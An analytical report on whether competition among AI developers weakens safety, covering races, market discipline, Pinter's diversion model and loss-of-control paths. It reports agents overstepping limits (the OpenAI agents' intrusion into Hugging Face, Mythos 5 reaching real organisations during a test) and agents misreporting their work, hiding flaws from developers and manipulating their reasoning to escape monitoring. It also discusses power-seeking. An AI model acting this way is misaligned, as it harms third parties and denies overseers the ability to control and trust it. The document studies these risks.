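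A player whose rival always plays Safe wins the whole prize with a single Unsafe move, at little risk even when the maximum risk is 90 percent. But if both players keep playing Unsafe, both end up far worse off than if they had played Safe, except at the lowest risk level.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses before the experiment, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but found no significant difference. They also expected general willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, to predict unsafe play, but it did not. They added the 10 percent condition later.

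The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions, starting from the second round. Among the other patterns in the data, the clearest was that people responded to their opponent. For a player who was level and had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe.

The evidence that falling behind makes players more likely to choose Unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, each step ahead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter in one of the two full statistical models, a barely significant effect (p = 0.048). In the other model, the effect was smaller and not significant (p = 0.113). For players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates point slightly the other way, with those ahead more likely to play Unsafe again.

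The game's rules may also explain some of the effect. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could collect the higher payments for Unsafe moves at no risk. Fernández Domingos and Han interpret unsafe play by people who were behind as fear of falling behind, but it could also be a sensible choice by players who weren't risking a setback. An AI company that is behind would still face a risk, because its system could cause a disaster even if the company lost the race.

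Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one. Any disaster also harmed only the player who caused it. When a disaster would mostly harm other people, as with AI, players might take more risks than they did here, or fewer if they cared about the victims.

### Language models as players

Companies increasingly use AI systems to help make decisions. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. Among seven AI models, the rate ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent.

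GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but it played differently from the human participants. People's strategies varied widely, while most models kept to a narrow range. People based their choices mainly on the opponent's last move. GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on the gap between the players, and two Gemini models' choices depended more on the maximum risk.

In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last, which looks like fear of falling behind. But when the prompt described its company's executive as fond of risk, the order reversed, and it chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last.

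The models may not have understood the game well enough for their choices to mean much. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time and the expected payoff 17 percent of the time. Larger models would probably do better, but we can still learn more from these results about the risks of letting a language model make such decisions than about how the people who run AI companies behave under pressure.

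### Why cause is hard to show

Researchers can't easily tell whether competition makes AI companies less careful, because every frontier developer has rivals and there are no similar companies without rivals to compare them with. Researchers could follow one company as its lead grows and shrinks, but its models become more capable over the same period, and public attention changes too. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring in 2026 while competition was intense, but it might have done even more safety work without competition.

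Secrecy also makes this question harder to answer. The most important decisions may be tests that a company never ran or delays that it considered and rejected, and these leave no public trace. OpenAI was not monitoring its model when the model broke into Hugging Face. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Leaving monitoring off also saved computing power that OpenAI could use to move faster. Both explanations could be true, and only people inside OpenAI could say how much each mattered.

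The companies' own explanations aren't conclusive, since a race is a convenient excuse for any of them. Anthropic's argument about collective action is consistent with the economic models and may well be sincere. It would be more convincing if internal records showed that Anthropic had planned a specific precaution and dropped it because of a competitor's actions.

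## Does the market reward agents that stay under control?

Developers might keep their agents under control even without a promise or rule requiring it, because customers won't pay for agents that ignore their instructions. An agent that refunds the wrong people, or rebuilds the whole billing system when asked for one repair, costs the customer money, and the customer can switch to another supplier. If enough customers switch, competition pushes developers to spend more on alignment.

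### The argument from ordinary business

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, treats AI as a technology like electricity or the internet. They expect companies to trust AI with important work only after it has done well at less important work. In one of their examples, someone sends a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. A robot that took this literally might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that its owner would switch it off and have it redesigned long before anyone gave such a system real power.

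Narayanan and Kapoor think markets reward safety where people can tell who caused a harm and the law holds that company responsible, as with aircraft and self-driving cars, according to a summary of their essay, Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They give social media as an example of a market where this doesn't happen, because it is much harder to trace a teenager's unhappiness to one app than a plane crash to one airline.

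The economist Batabyal (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, sees Waymo's record, compared with Uber's and Tesla's, as a sign that markets often reward caution. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, while Waymo continued and now runs a large driverless taxi service. Uber was also losing a lot of money at the time, so the crash was probably not its only reason to sell.

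Kapoor and Narayanan's later writing relies less on the market than the slogan "normal technology" might suggest. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), they write that "we don't think the AI transition will be smooth by default". The essay is about people misusing AI, and it recommends that governments pay for better defences in places like hospitals and schools. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) accepts that alignment is unsolved and that safety therefore can't depend on training alone, and it recommends independent audits and keeping AI from running critical systems by itself. The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes another proposal Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote, to measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy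 because reliability lags behind. Buyers would find it easier to pay for reliability if they could compare it between products.

### When safety work pays for itself

The optimists' strongest evidence is the history of training with human feedback. A model trained only to predict text may answer a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. To fix this, developers ask people to choose the better of two answers, over many pairs. They train a second model to predict those choices, then use reinforcement learning to make the first model produce answers the second rates highly.

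In results OpenAI published in 2022, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with this method to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no such training. Models trained with the method also produced toxic text about a quarter less often when asked to be respectful. The extra training for the largest model took less than 2 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. The method came from alignment research and helped create the market for chatbots. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, calls it key to training early AI assistants.

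*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that alignment can make a model more useful. Its example is GPT-4, which is both better aligned and far more useful than the raw model it was trained from. If alignment usually has this effect, the alignment tax is negative, and even a developer that cares only about profit will pay for safety.

Even in this case, alignment slightly reduced some capabilities. According to leerob's *Alignment Tax*, the first models trained to follow instructions became much more useful but slightly worse at some academic tests, because training for one skill can overwrite another. Developers limit this loss by penalising a model for drifting too far from the original model. Customers barely noticed the loss, since few of them chose models for their academic test scores.

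However, the comparison between GPT-4 and its raw model shows the combined value of all its alignment training. A developer deciding whether to do more needs to know the value of the next piece of work, which may be quite different. For example, OpenAI's new monitoring uses extra computing power, but a customer whose agent was already behaving well would see no improvement. A comment on *The case for a negative alignment tax* similarly argues that the alignment tax is small but positive for an agent that checks the ethics of each plan before acting, because the check takes slightly longer than considering only cost and effectiveness.

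Companies take some precautions for both safety and business reasons. When OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, it hid the model's written reasoning from users. Pachocki says the main reason was to avoid pressure to train the reasoning to look good, which could have taught the model to leave bad intentions out of it. A secondary reason was to stop others from training their own models on the reasoning. Outsiders cannot easily tell how long such a precaution would last if the business reason disappeared.

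### What a customer can see

Pachocki distinguishes two kinds of alignment. *Goal alignment* is whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal someone gives it, which includes following instructions and working out what people want. *Value alignment* is whether it holds to general principles and acts reasonably when its objectives are unclear or conflict, or when the situation is unfamiliar. Future AIs must also keep to human values whether or not they believe people are supervising them. Pachocki calls work on goal alignment "extremely practically relevant", but means value alignment when discussing the field's long-term importance.

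Buyers can see goal alignment quite easily. The billing company can check whether its customers still pay twice, and it will notice if the agent keeps misunderstanding requests. It can also see some value alignment. If the agent has no instructions about emailing customers and sends 40,000 of them an apology for a fault that affected twelve, the company will want an agent with better judgment. Pachocki accepts that the boundary between goal and value alignment is blurry, because pursuing a goal properly often means inferring the values behind it.

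Customers have much more trouble judging rare failures. Suppose one agent does something seriously wrong in one task out of 10,000, and a rival's agent in one out of 100,000. After 1,000 tasks each, about 90 percent of the first agent's customers and 99 percent of the second's will have had no such failure. Most customers therefore can't tell which agent is ten times safer, and have no reason to pay more for it. The developer can learn much more if it looks at failures across all its customers. If they run a million tasks a day, the worse agent fails about 100 times a day.

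The argument that the market rewards agents that stay under control assumes that people notice failures. An agent that misbehaves only when nobody is watching, and hides what it did, looks like a good product. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) compares this to the problem of an employer whose worker knows more about the job than the employer does. The usual remedies are incentives, monitoring and penalties, but Kolt doubts that these will work well on agents whose decisions people can't interpret and which act too fast and too often for people to follow.

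Commercial pressure could make hidden misbehaviour harder to find. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* describes a scenario in which developers catch an AI hiding flaws in its work and train it to stop. The training may make the AI honest, or it may only teach it to avoid the kinds of cheating that developers can catch. If developers repeat this until they see no more misbehaviour, the product sells well either way. The scenario is hypothetical, but Pachocki reports a related weakness in real training, where rewarding good conduct works well on average but depends on which situations the training covered. In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people while breaking into computers that were clearly outside their task.

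Developers may also be losing some of their own ability to check their models. OpenAI relies heavily on reading its models' written reasoning, but Pachocki reports that this is becoming less dependable, partly because the models are getting better at manipulating their reasoning and can do more without writing it down.

### Harm to other people

Even a perfectly informed customer would pay mainly to avoid harm to itself. The rest is an externality. Suppose a developer's agent has a 2 percent chance each year of causing $5 billion of damage, which is an expected loss of $100 million. The developer would bear a tenth of the damage and strangers the rest. It can buy three precautions, each of which prevents the same amount of expected loss whatever else is in place:

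| Precaution | Cost ($ million) | Expected loss prevented ($ million) | Developer's share of that ($ million) | Does the developer buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a known gap in the network | 1 | 40 | 4 | Yes |
| Monitor every action | 6 | 30 | 3 | No |
| Delay release for an outside review | 15 | 20 | 2 | No |

All three precautions are worth buying for society as a whole. Together they cost $22 million and leave an expected loss of $10 million, for a total of $32 million. The developer buys only the precaution that costs less than a tenth of the loss it prevents. That precaution costs $1 million and leaves an expected loss of $60 million, for a total of $61 million.

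Extra sales can close part of this gap. If monitoring also made the agent more reliable and brought in $4 million of extra profit, the developer would gain $7 million from a precaution that costs $6 million, and would buy it. The outside review would need to bring in more than $13 million of extra profit. Sales can therefore cover the cost of precautions that mainly benefit strangers, but only if customers happen to value them too. Liability and insurance would instead raise the developer's share of the loss.

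### Pinter's model of prices and misaligned agents

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) studies whether prices might restrain agents even if nobody can see what the agents are doing. Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, but the paper gives his own views.

In the model, each firm hands an amount of computing capacity, *A*, to an AI agent. The agent uses *a* for useful work and diverts *b* to an unauthorised task that earns it a "proxy score", such as passing a test without solving the problem the test was for. The owner knows that the agent may do this but can't prevent it. The agent maximises:

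m × profit(a) + ψ × ln(1 + b/b₀)

Here ψ is the weight the agent gives to the proxy score, and b₀ determines how quickly further diversion loses its appeal. The share of profits that firms can expect to keep, *m*, depends on a disaster that would hit every firm at once. The more capacity all the agents together divert, *X*, the likelier that disaster is:

chance of disaster: q = 1 − e^(−ξX)

expected share kept: m = 1 − (1 − ρ)q

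where ξ measures how dangerous diversion is and ρ is the share of output that survives a disaster.

Prices discourage diversion because useful AI work becomes more valuable as it grows scarce. If agents divert more, workers have less useful AI to work with, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable. The agent cares about profit as well as its score, so it has a reason to return to useful work.

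The shared risk weakens this effect. A disaster destroys profits but not the proxy score, because a coding agent can get credit for passing a test today even if its firm is ruined tomorrow. When agents divert more, a disaster becomes more likely, which lowers the expected return on useful work and makes diversion relatively more attractive.

Pinter's numerical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose agents divert half of all capacity. Without any shared risk, one more unit of useful work would be worth about nine times as much to an agent as one more unit of diversion, so diversion would fall back to about 1.4 percent. With the shared risk, further diversion is worth about 21 percent more than useful work, and the agents divert still more. The example has three equilibria:

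| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity diverted | 3% | 35% | 87% |
| Chance of a disaster | 14% | 83% | 99% |
| Output before any disaster, compared with no diversion | 99% | 92% | 66% |

The agents, the technology and the firms are the same in all three equilibria. Agents divert little if they expect little diversion, because profits then look safe, and divert a lot if they expect a lot, because profits then look likely to be lost, so either expectation comes true. The middle equilibrium is unstable, because a small change in expectations moves the economy away from it. If the agents gave the proxy score about 18 percent more weight, the low-diversion equilibrium would disappear, leaving only the high-diversion one.

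These numbers illustrate a possibility and are not a forecast. In the example, a disaster destroys 99 percent of output. With the other values unchanged, Pinter's formula guarantees a single equilibrium if a disaster destroys less than about 58 percent of it.

To get more plausible values, Pinter asked four language models, three times each, to assess an imaginary group of 10,000 software firms over one year. Their central answers all give a single equilibrium, in which agents divert 1 to 6.6 percent of capacity and the chance of a disaster, meaning a loss of at least 5 percent of output, is 0.1 to 1.3 percent. The shared risk increases diversion by at most about an eighth of a percentage point.

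This is weak evidence that diversion is low, because the low figures came from asking language models how much agents would divert without shared risk. Pinter acknowledges that low diversion is "largely an input". The figures also varied by model, from about 1 to 2 percent for Claude and GPT to 4 to 6.5 percent for Gemini and Grok. Two of the 36 additional scenarios that the models supplied led to disaster probabilities of about 68 and 83 percent.

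In Pinter's model, owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make cheating harder. They don't necessarily buy too little of it, because when every firm verifies more, useful production and wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and partly cancels the benefit. But if all firms moved a little money from AI capacity to verification, people would be better off, because agents would divert less and a disaster would become less likely. In the basic model, firms also buy too much AI capacity, since each ignores the risk it adds for everyone else. With two industries, firms can instead buy too little, because more AI in one industry can make useful work in the other more valuable.

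The price effect depends on agents caring about their firm's profits. Pinter suggests that they might, for example because revenue pays for their computing power, but an agent that wanted only a high test score would not respond to wages. The model also leaves out the optimists' main mechanism, firms switching to a supplier with better-behaved agents, which Pinter suggests as a subject for later work.

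### Who paid for the incidents of 2026

The agent incidents that OpenAI disclosed in 2026 give a rough test of these arguments. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the Hugging Face intrusion did not affect its customers' data or the products it sells. Much of the harm fell on other companies, as in the externality example, though OpenAI also bore some of it through delayed training and extra monitoring. Scientific American described the disclosed damage as limited.

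OpenAI ran the agents under weaker safeguards than it uses for its products because it wanted to measure everything the models could do, which is a legitimate aim for a test. Still, stronger safeguards on products are what one would expect if customers were paying for control. The case is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue, according to 4o4 AI's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that the risks of AI arise when people deploy it and not while companies develop it. OpenAI never meant to release the main model behind the intrusion, so no customer could have refused to buy it.

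The agents' persistence, which customers probably like, was one cause of the intrusion. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even on test questions that seemed impossible, and that they took greater risks the longer they worked. A company that leaves an agent to work overnight wants it to be persistent, and an agent that stopped whenever a task became difficult would be harder to sell. Developers therefore have to find a way to remove the willingness to break rules while keeping the persistence.

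The fact that other parties would bear some of the loss can't fully explain why OpenAI was unprepared. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that very basic engineering practices would have prevented the intrusion. If so, OpenAI failed to take precautions that were probably cheap enough to justify by its own potential losses alone. A company that badly underestimates a risk will spend too little on preventing it, even if it would bear the whole loss.

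*Quick notes on the OpenAI-Hugging face cyberattack* reports that OpenAI admitted Hugging Face, the victim, to a programme for trusted partners and that the two companies investigated the intrusion together. Lawfare notes that neither company called for regulation, and that the way they presented the breach also made it a "product demo". Lawfare does not suggest that OpenAI planned this. But an agent that can break into a well-known technology company is evidently very capable, and some buyers may remember that more than the failure of control.

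It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's customers or investors punished it. In August, a few weeks after the disclosure, its coding agent Codex was still growing much faster than Anthropic's Claude Code. Customers don't seem to have left in large numbers, but growth might have been faster without the incident, and the customers' own agents had not misbehaved. Buyers may also protect themselves instead of leaving. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) urged every company to rethink how it secures its agents. Doing so would create demand for control even if OpenAI lost no sales.

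The political reaction is easier to see. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* lists questions from Congress, an industry pledge, disclosures by two other AI companies and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, and Lieu cited the incident as an example of the problem it addresses, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*. A bill has little effect on a company unless it becomes law, but the prospect of a new law gives the company a reason to avoid another incident, even though the incident may not hurt its sales.

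## Does competitive pressure make loss of control more likely?

Competition could lead to loss of control in at least four ways. Developers might release agents they don't understand. Firms and governments might hand over decisions to AI because their rivals do. The agents with the fewest ethical constraints might spread most widely, and companies might let AI take over building AI. However, a precaution that a developer drops to keep up with its rivals may never have made a difference.

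### Releasing agents nobody understands yet

Developers have to infer an agent's aims from its behaviour because they can't look them up in its code. Pachocki describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company and become harder to interpret as models improve. Good tests therefore take time, and a developer in a race risks falling behind its competitors while it runs them.

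Suppose that one new model in 100 has a dangerous aim, and that thorough tests catch 90 percent of such models while hurried tests catch half. If developers train 20 models, the chance that at least one dangerous model gets through is about 2 percent with thorough tests and 9.5 percent with hurried ones.

Tests in 2026 revealed behaviour that nobody had intended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The institute asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and deliberately left the model connected to the internet. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

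Anthropic also found four cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had given them access. Anthropic didn't discover one break-in from January 2026 until August, because its first search had missed some of the transcripts. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

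In these cases, developers could not predict how their agents would behave. Competition may not have been the reason, since a company without rivals could also have set up a test badly.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes more ordinary misconduct, such as agents overselling their work. Its author expects to see more of this than most users do, because he often gives agents very difficult, hard-to-check tasks and lets them run on their own for a long time. Buyers gain most from using agents for this kind of work, so competition is likely to increase their use in the conditions where their faults are most common.

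Some officials knowingly accept the risks of moving fast. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) quotes a US defence statement that the dangers of moving slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". CNAS itself expects trust to replace capability as the main limit on military AI, because armed forces can't make full use of systems they don't trust.

### Would a misaligned agent seek power?

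Breaking into a computer during a test is a long way from taking control of the world. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading arguments don't establish that agents would go that far. He separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
- Agents with many different goals are likely to pursue power.
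- They are likely to pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, an agent could find power useful without wanting it enough to disempower everyone. A prediction of catastrophe depends on the much stronger claim that the agent would want power that much.

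Misalignment alone doesn't establish a risk of losing control. An agent that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned but harmless. Researchers have trained agents with stranger goals, such as one that learned to collect keys when it was supposed to open chests. But many of these examples involve very simple systems, and Thorstad thinks a language model is much less likely to misunderstand its task so badly. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

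Thorstad also examines an attempt by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021 to prove mathematically that agents tend to seek power. They define the power an agent has in a situation *s* as:

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward the agent gets now for being in situation s, and V*(s) is the most reward it could collect from s onward. γ is the weight it gives to future reward, and E is an average over the goals it might have. A situation is therefore powerful if an agent starting there could do well on average across those goals.

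Turner and colleagues prove that agents tend to have more power in this sense when they have more options, and that they usually do best by keeping their options open. For example, suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on and settle in any of 99 other states. If its values were shuffled at random among the 100 outcomes, shutdown would be its favourite only 1 percent of the time.

Thorstad replies by adding Dreamland, a place the agent can enter but never leave, and where it can only do harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland replaces shutdown and has 297 states, the same count gives a 75 percent chance that the agent's favourite state is in Dreamland. If the counting argument is right, developers could make most agents safe just by telling them about Dreamland. If instead a sensible agent would see that those states are much the same, then the number of states is weak evidence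 of whether it would avoid shutdown.

Developers don't choose an agent's values at random. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that a theorem that assumes nothing about designers shows at most that they should use some judgment. He adds that the models behind such theorems treat agents as clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't.

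These are good objections to the theorems, but they don't show that power-seeking is unlikely. GPT-4o's answer shows that it knew what it ought to say. But Pachocki worries that a model that usually has well-meaning thoughts can learn to bend them to suit the goal when later training rewards it for achieving very hard objectives. He thinks this probably happened in recent security incidents involving another company's model.

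The incidents of 2026 support the second of Thorstad's claims better than the third. The agents gained access they weren't supposed to have, apparently to finish their tasks, and there is no sign that they aimed to rule anyone. If the chance of a dangerous aim were one in 100,000 instead of one in 100, the chance that hurried testing of 20 models would miss a dangerous one would be only about 0.01 percent, and hurrying would hardly matter. But nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. Developers would need careful tests to find out, so a company that hurries also learns less about whether hurrying is safe.

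### Handing over decisions because rivals do

People could also lose control of agents that never disobey an instruction. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Companies and states also depend on human work, so they can't neglect people too badly without harming themselves. In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP. If AI did most of the work, people would have less leverage from striking and less money to spend.

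In the earlier example of a country with a national income of 100, taxes on wages provide 18 of the government's 24 units of revenue, or three-quarters. If agents double the economy and the whole gain goes to profits, wage taxes fall to 46 percent of revenue. If wages then fall by two-thirds while total income stays the same, their share falls to 18 percent. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by AI profits has little incentive to give its citizens a say.

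Competitive pressure makes loss of control more likely because a company that keeps strict human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't. AI can work without rest, and a company can copy it for the price of the computing power. Companies and workers may also stop investing in human skills they expect AI to replace, even before it can, which would make it harder to keep people in those jobs later.

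Most of the evidence concerns incentives, since the predicted outcome hasn't happened. Labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60 percent for more than a century. In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues could point to only a small share of economic decisions that people had delegated to algorithms, in areas such as trading, logistics and product recommendations. AI agents have since taken over much programming work, but this is weak evidence about the whole economy because programming is only one occupation.

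People can also take authority back when delegation goes badly. California did this when it barred Waymo's cars from freeways. A company whose agent refunds the wrong customers can have an employee approve refunds again.

Competition can make it expensive for a company to bring back human approval of an AI agent's decisions. Suppose a company's profit is 8 percent of its revenue, and bringing back approval would cost 12 percent of revenue while preventing mistakes that cost it 3 percent. If competition keeps the company from raising its prices, it would end up losing 1 percent, so it lets the agent keep acting without approval, even if the mistakes do far more damage to other people. If every competitor had to restore human approval, they could all raise their prices to cover it. But Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from AI to use their money to influence governments and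 public opinion, which would make such a requirement harder to pass.

People might also lose control without any obvious failure to correct. Kulveit and colleagues describe "relative disempowerment", in which people become richer while their influence over the economy shrinks. GDP would grow quickly, and most people might be pleased. In the worse case of absolute disempowerment, AI systems would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people would struggle to meet basic needs. By then they might have too little economic or political power to change their situation.

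Taking authority back from AI should work best when the harm is quick, visible and falls on whoever delegated the decision. It protects much less against harms that build up slowly or fall on others. Still, Kulveit and colleagues go too far when they write that those who resist delegation will eventually be displaced, because this assumes that AI becomes better than people at almost everything and that laws don't reserve important jobs for humans. If AI remains as poor a substitute for human review as Demirer and colleagues found in software, companies will still need people, who will keep some of their bargaining power.

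### Which agents spread

Competition could also change the kind of agents that people rely on. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI meets the usual conditions for natural selection because agents vary, later versions keep many traits of earlier ones, and companies copy the successful versions and abandon the rest.

In one of Hendrycks's examples, most companies tell their agents not to break the law, but a less responsible company tells its agent not to get caught. That agent can do everything the others can, and it can also break the law when it is unlikely to be caught. It may rarely do so, but it will sometimes earn more as a result, so its design will spread. Agents that acquire resources or make themselves hard to switch off should also last longer. Hendrycks calls this combination of traits "selfishness", meaning that the agents pursue their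 own interests with little regard for humans.

Even a small advantage could be enough. Suppose 1 percent of agents have weak constraints, and their numbers grow 2 percent faster than the others' each time companies decide which agents to keep. The number of rounds before they make up half of all agents is:

n = ln(99)/ln(1.02) ≈ 232

This takes about 19 years if companies choose once a month, but less than eight months if software chooses every day. Hendrycks similarly argues that the number of generations matters more than the number of years, and AI generations could be extremely short.

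In AI development, however, people do most of the choosing, unlike in nature. Dogs became tame because people preferred to keep and breed the friendly ones. In a somewhat similar way, models trained to follow instructions have largely replaced raw models that only continued text.

Hendrycks doubts that building AI systems gives people much control over which ones succeed. A developer that insists on strong constraints may lose customers to one that doesn't. Buyers also can't reject an agent for misconduct it hides from them. And if AI systems develop their own successors, people will make fewer of the choices about which systems succeed.

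Which traits spread depends on what companies gain and lose from each one. In the example, if fines and lost business cut 3 percent from the less constrained agents' growth each round, those agents would shrink as a share of the total. Selection is therefore dangerous mainly where courts and customers can't detect bad conduct, or where the penalties are too small.

Hendrycks presents his scenario as speculative and has no data on how real populations of agents change. The market also has less variety than his argument suggests, because most products use models from a few developers. A developer that finds a bad trait in its model can remove it from thousands of products at once, but selection is most likely to preserve the traits that nobody has noticed.

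### AI that builds AI

Competition may have its most direct effect on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the research that produces its successors. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the company focuses its research on recursive self-improvement because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". He adds that this doesn't mean a great acceleration is the right choice for researchers collectively, especially in the short term.

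The same incentive affects what AI becomes good at. Pachocki says OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research but doesn't prioritize this, because self-improvement and automated alignment research are more urgent. In a commentary on Pachocki's essay, Mowshowitz blames competitive pressure for this choice. He also points out that a system able to do alignment research would look very similar to one able to improve itself, so a company can't easily build one without the other.

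According to Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, OpenAI was reporting 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work by September 2026. OpenAI published the figure the same day Pachocki called for an industry slowdown. The figure doesn't mean that research had become four times as fast, because a day of agent work may be worth less than a day of human work.

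METR has produced better evidence about Anthropic by examining internal data for 11 weeks and interviewing about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

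The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier speed, depending on how METR analysed the test results. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. It is unclear how well the finding applies to messier work without definite answers.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic has equally good safety and commercial reasons not to help rivals go faster. Either way, competition leaves the public unable to check some of the most important evidence about the risk.

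Anthropic had already told the public less than it told METR. In August, it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

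Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers must be for a company's progress to double. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The calculation has three steps:

1. Models improve through more computing power and better methods. If each normally provides half the progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
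2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of the researchers' work, so they must do about four to nine times as much.
3. Researchers find the easiest improvements first. After several months of faster progress, the speed-up they need may be about ten times.

Cotra stresses that the result is very uncertain, but it is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report. The result means that each researcher does ten days' work in one day, which is much more useful than having ten people on the same job.

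Faster research makes the other problems harder to solve. If a company needs two months to test each new model, testing takes a third of a six-month development cycle but two-thirds of a three-month one. People may also understand less about how each model was developed, and a misaligned agent might pass its aims on to its successors. Pachocki thinks keeping people involved in automated research is harder than automating it.

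### Can safety research speed up too?

The agents that improve AI capabilities could also work on keeping AI under control. Pachocki wants automated research to focus on alignment and monitoring, and he notes that general progress has often helped both. For example, companies could monitor models' written reasoning only after they had built models that reasoned in writing.

Safety research would have to speed up a lot to keep pace with capabilities. Suppose a dangerous capability is 24 months away at the old speed, and the research needed to control it would also take 24 months. If capabilities start to improve twice as fast, only 12 months are left. If people must do half the safety work themselves, such as judging whether a result can be trusted, and agents do the other half ten times as fast, the research would still take 13.2 months, so the capability would arrive first.

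Pachocki's reason to expect such an imbalance is that present training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. Researchers can check whether a program runs faster, but it is much harder to tell whether a model will behave well in an unfamiliar situation. He warns that progress in alignment may not sufficiently outpace progress in general intelligence.

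A company could make up for this by giving safety research a larger share of its agents' work, but in a race, doing so risks falling behind. In Gan's model, developers also respond to more productive safety research by moving faster, which cancels part of the benefit. Automation could still make AI safer overall, but a company under competitive pressure has less reason to use it for that purpose.

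### Could competition make AI safer?

Some people think a competitive industry is safer than a single developer or an industry that slows down. If several companies have agents of similar strength, any one agent would find it hard to take over, because the others could expose or resist it. One company's agent might also notice misconduct by a rival's agent that the rival had missed.

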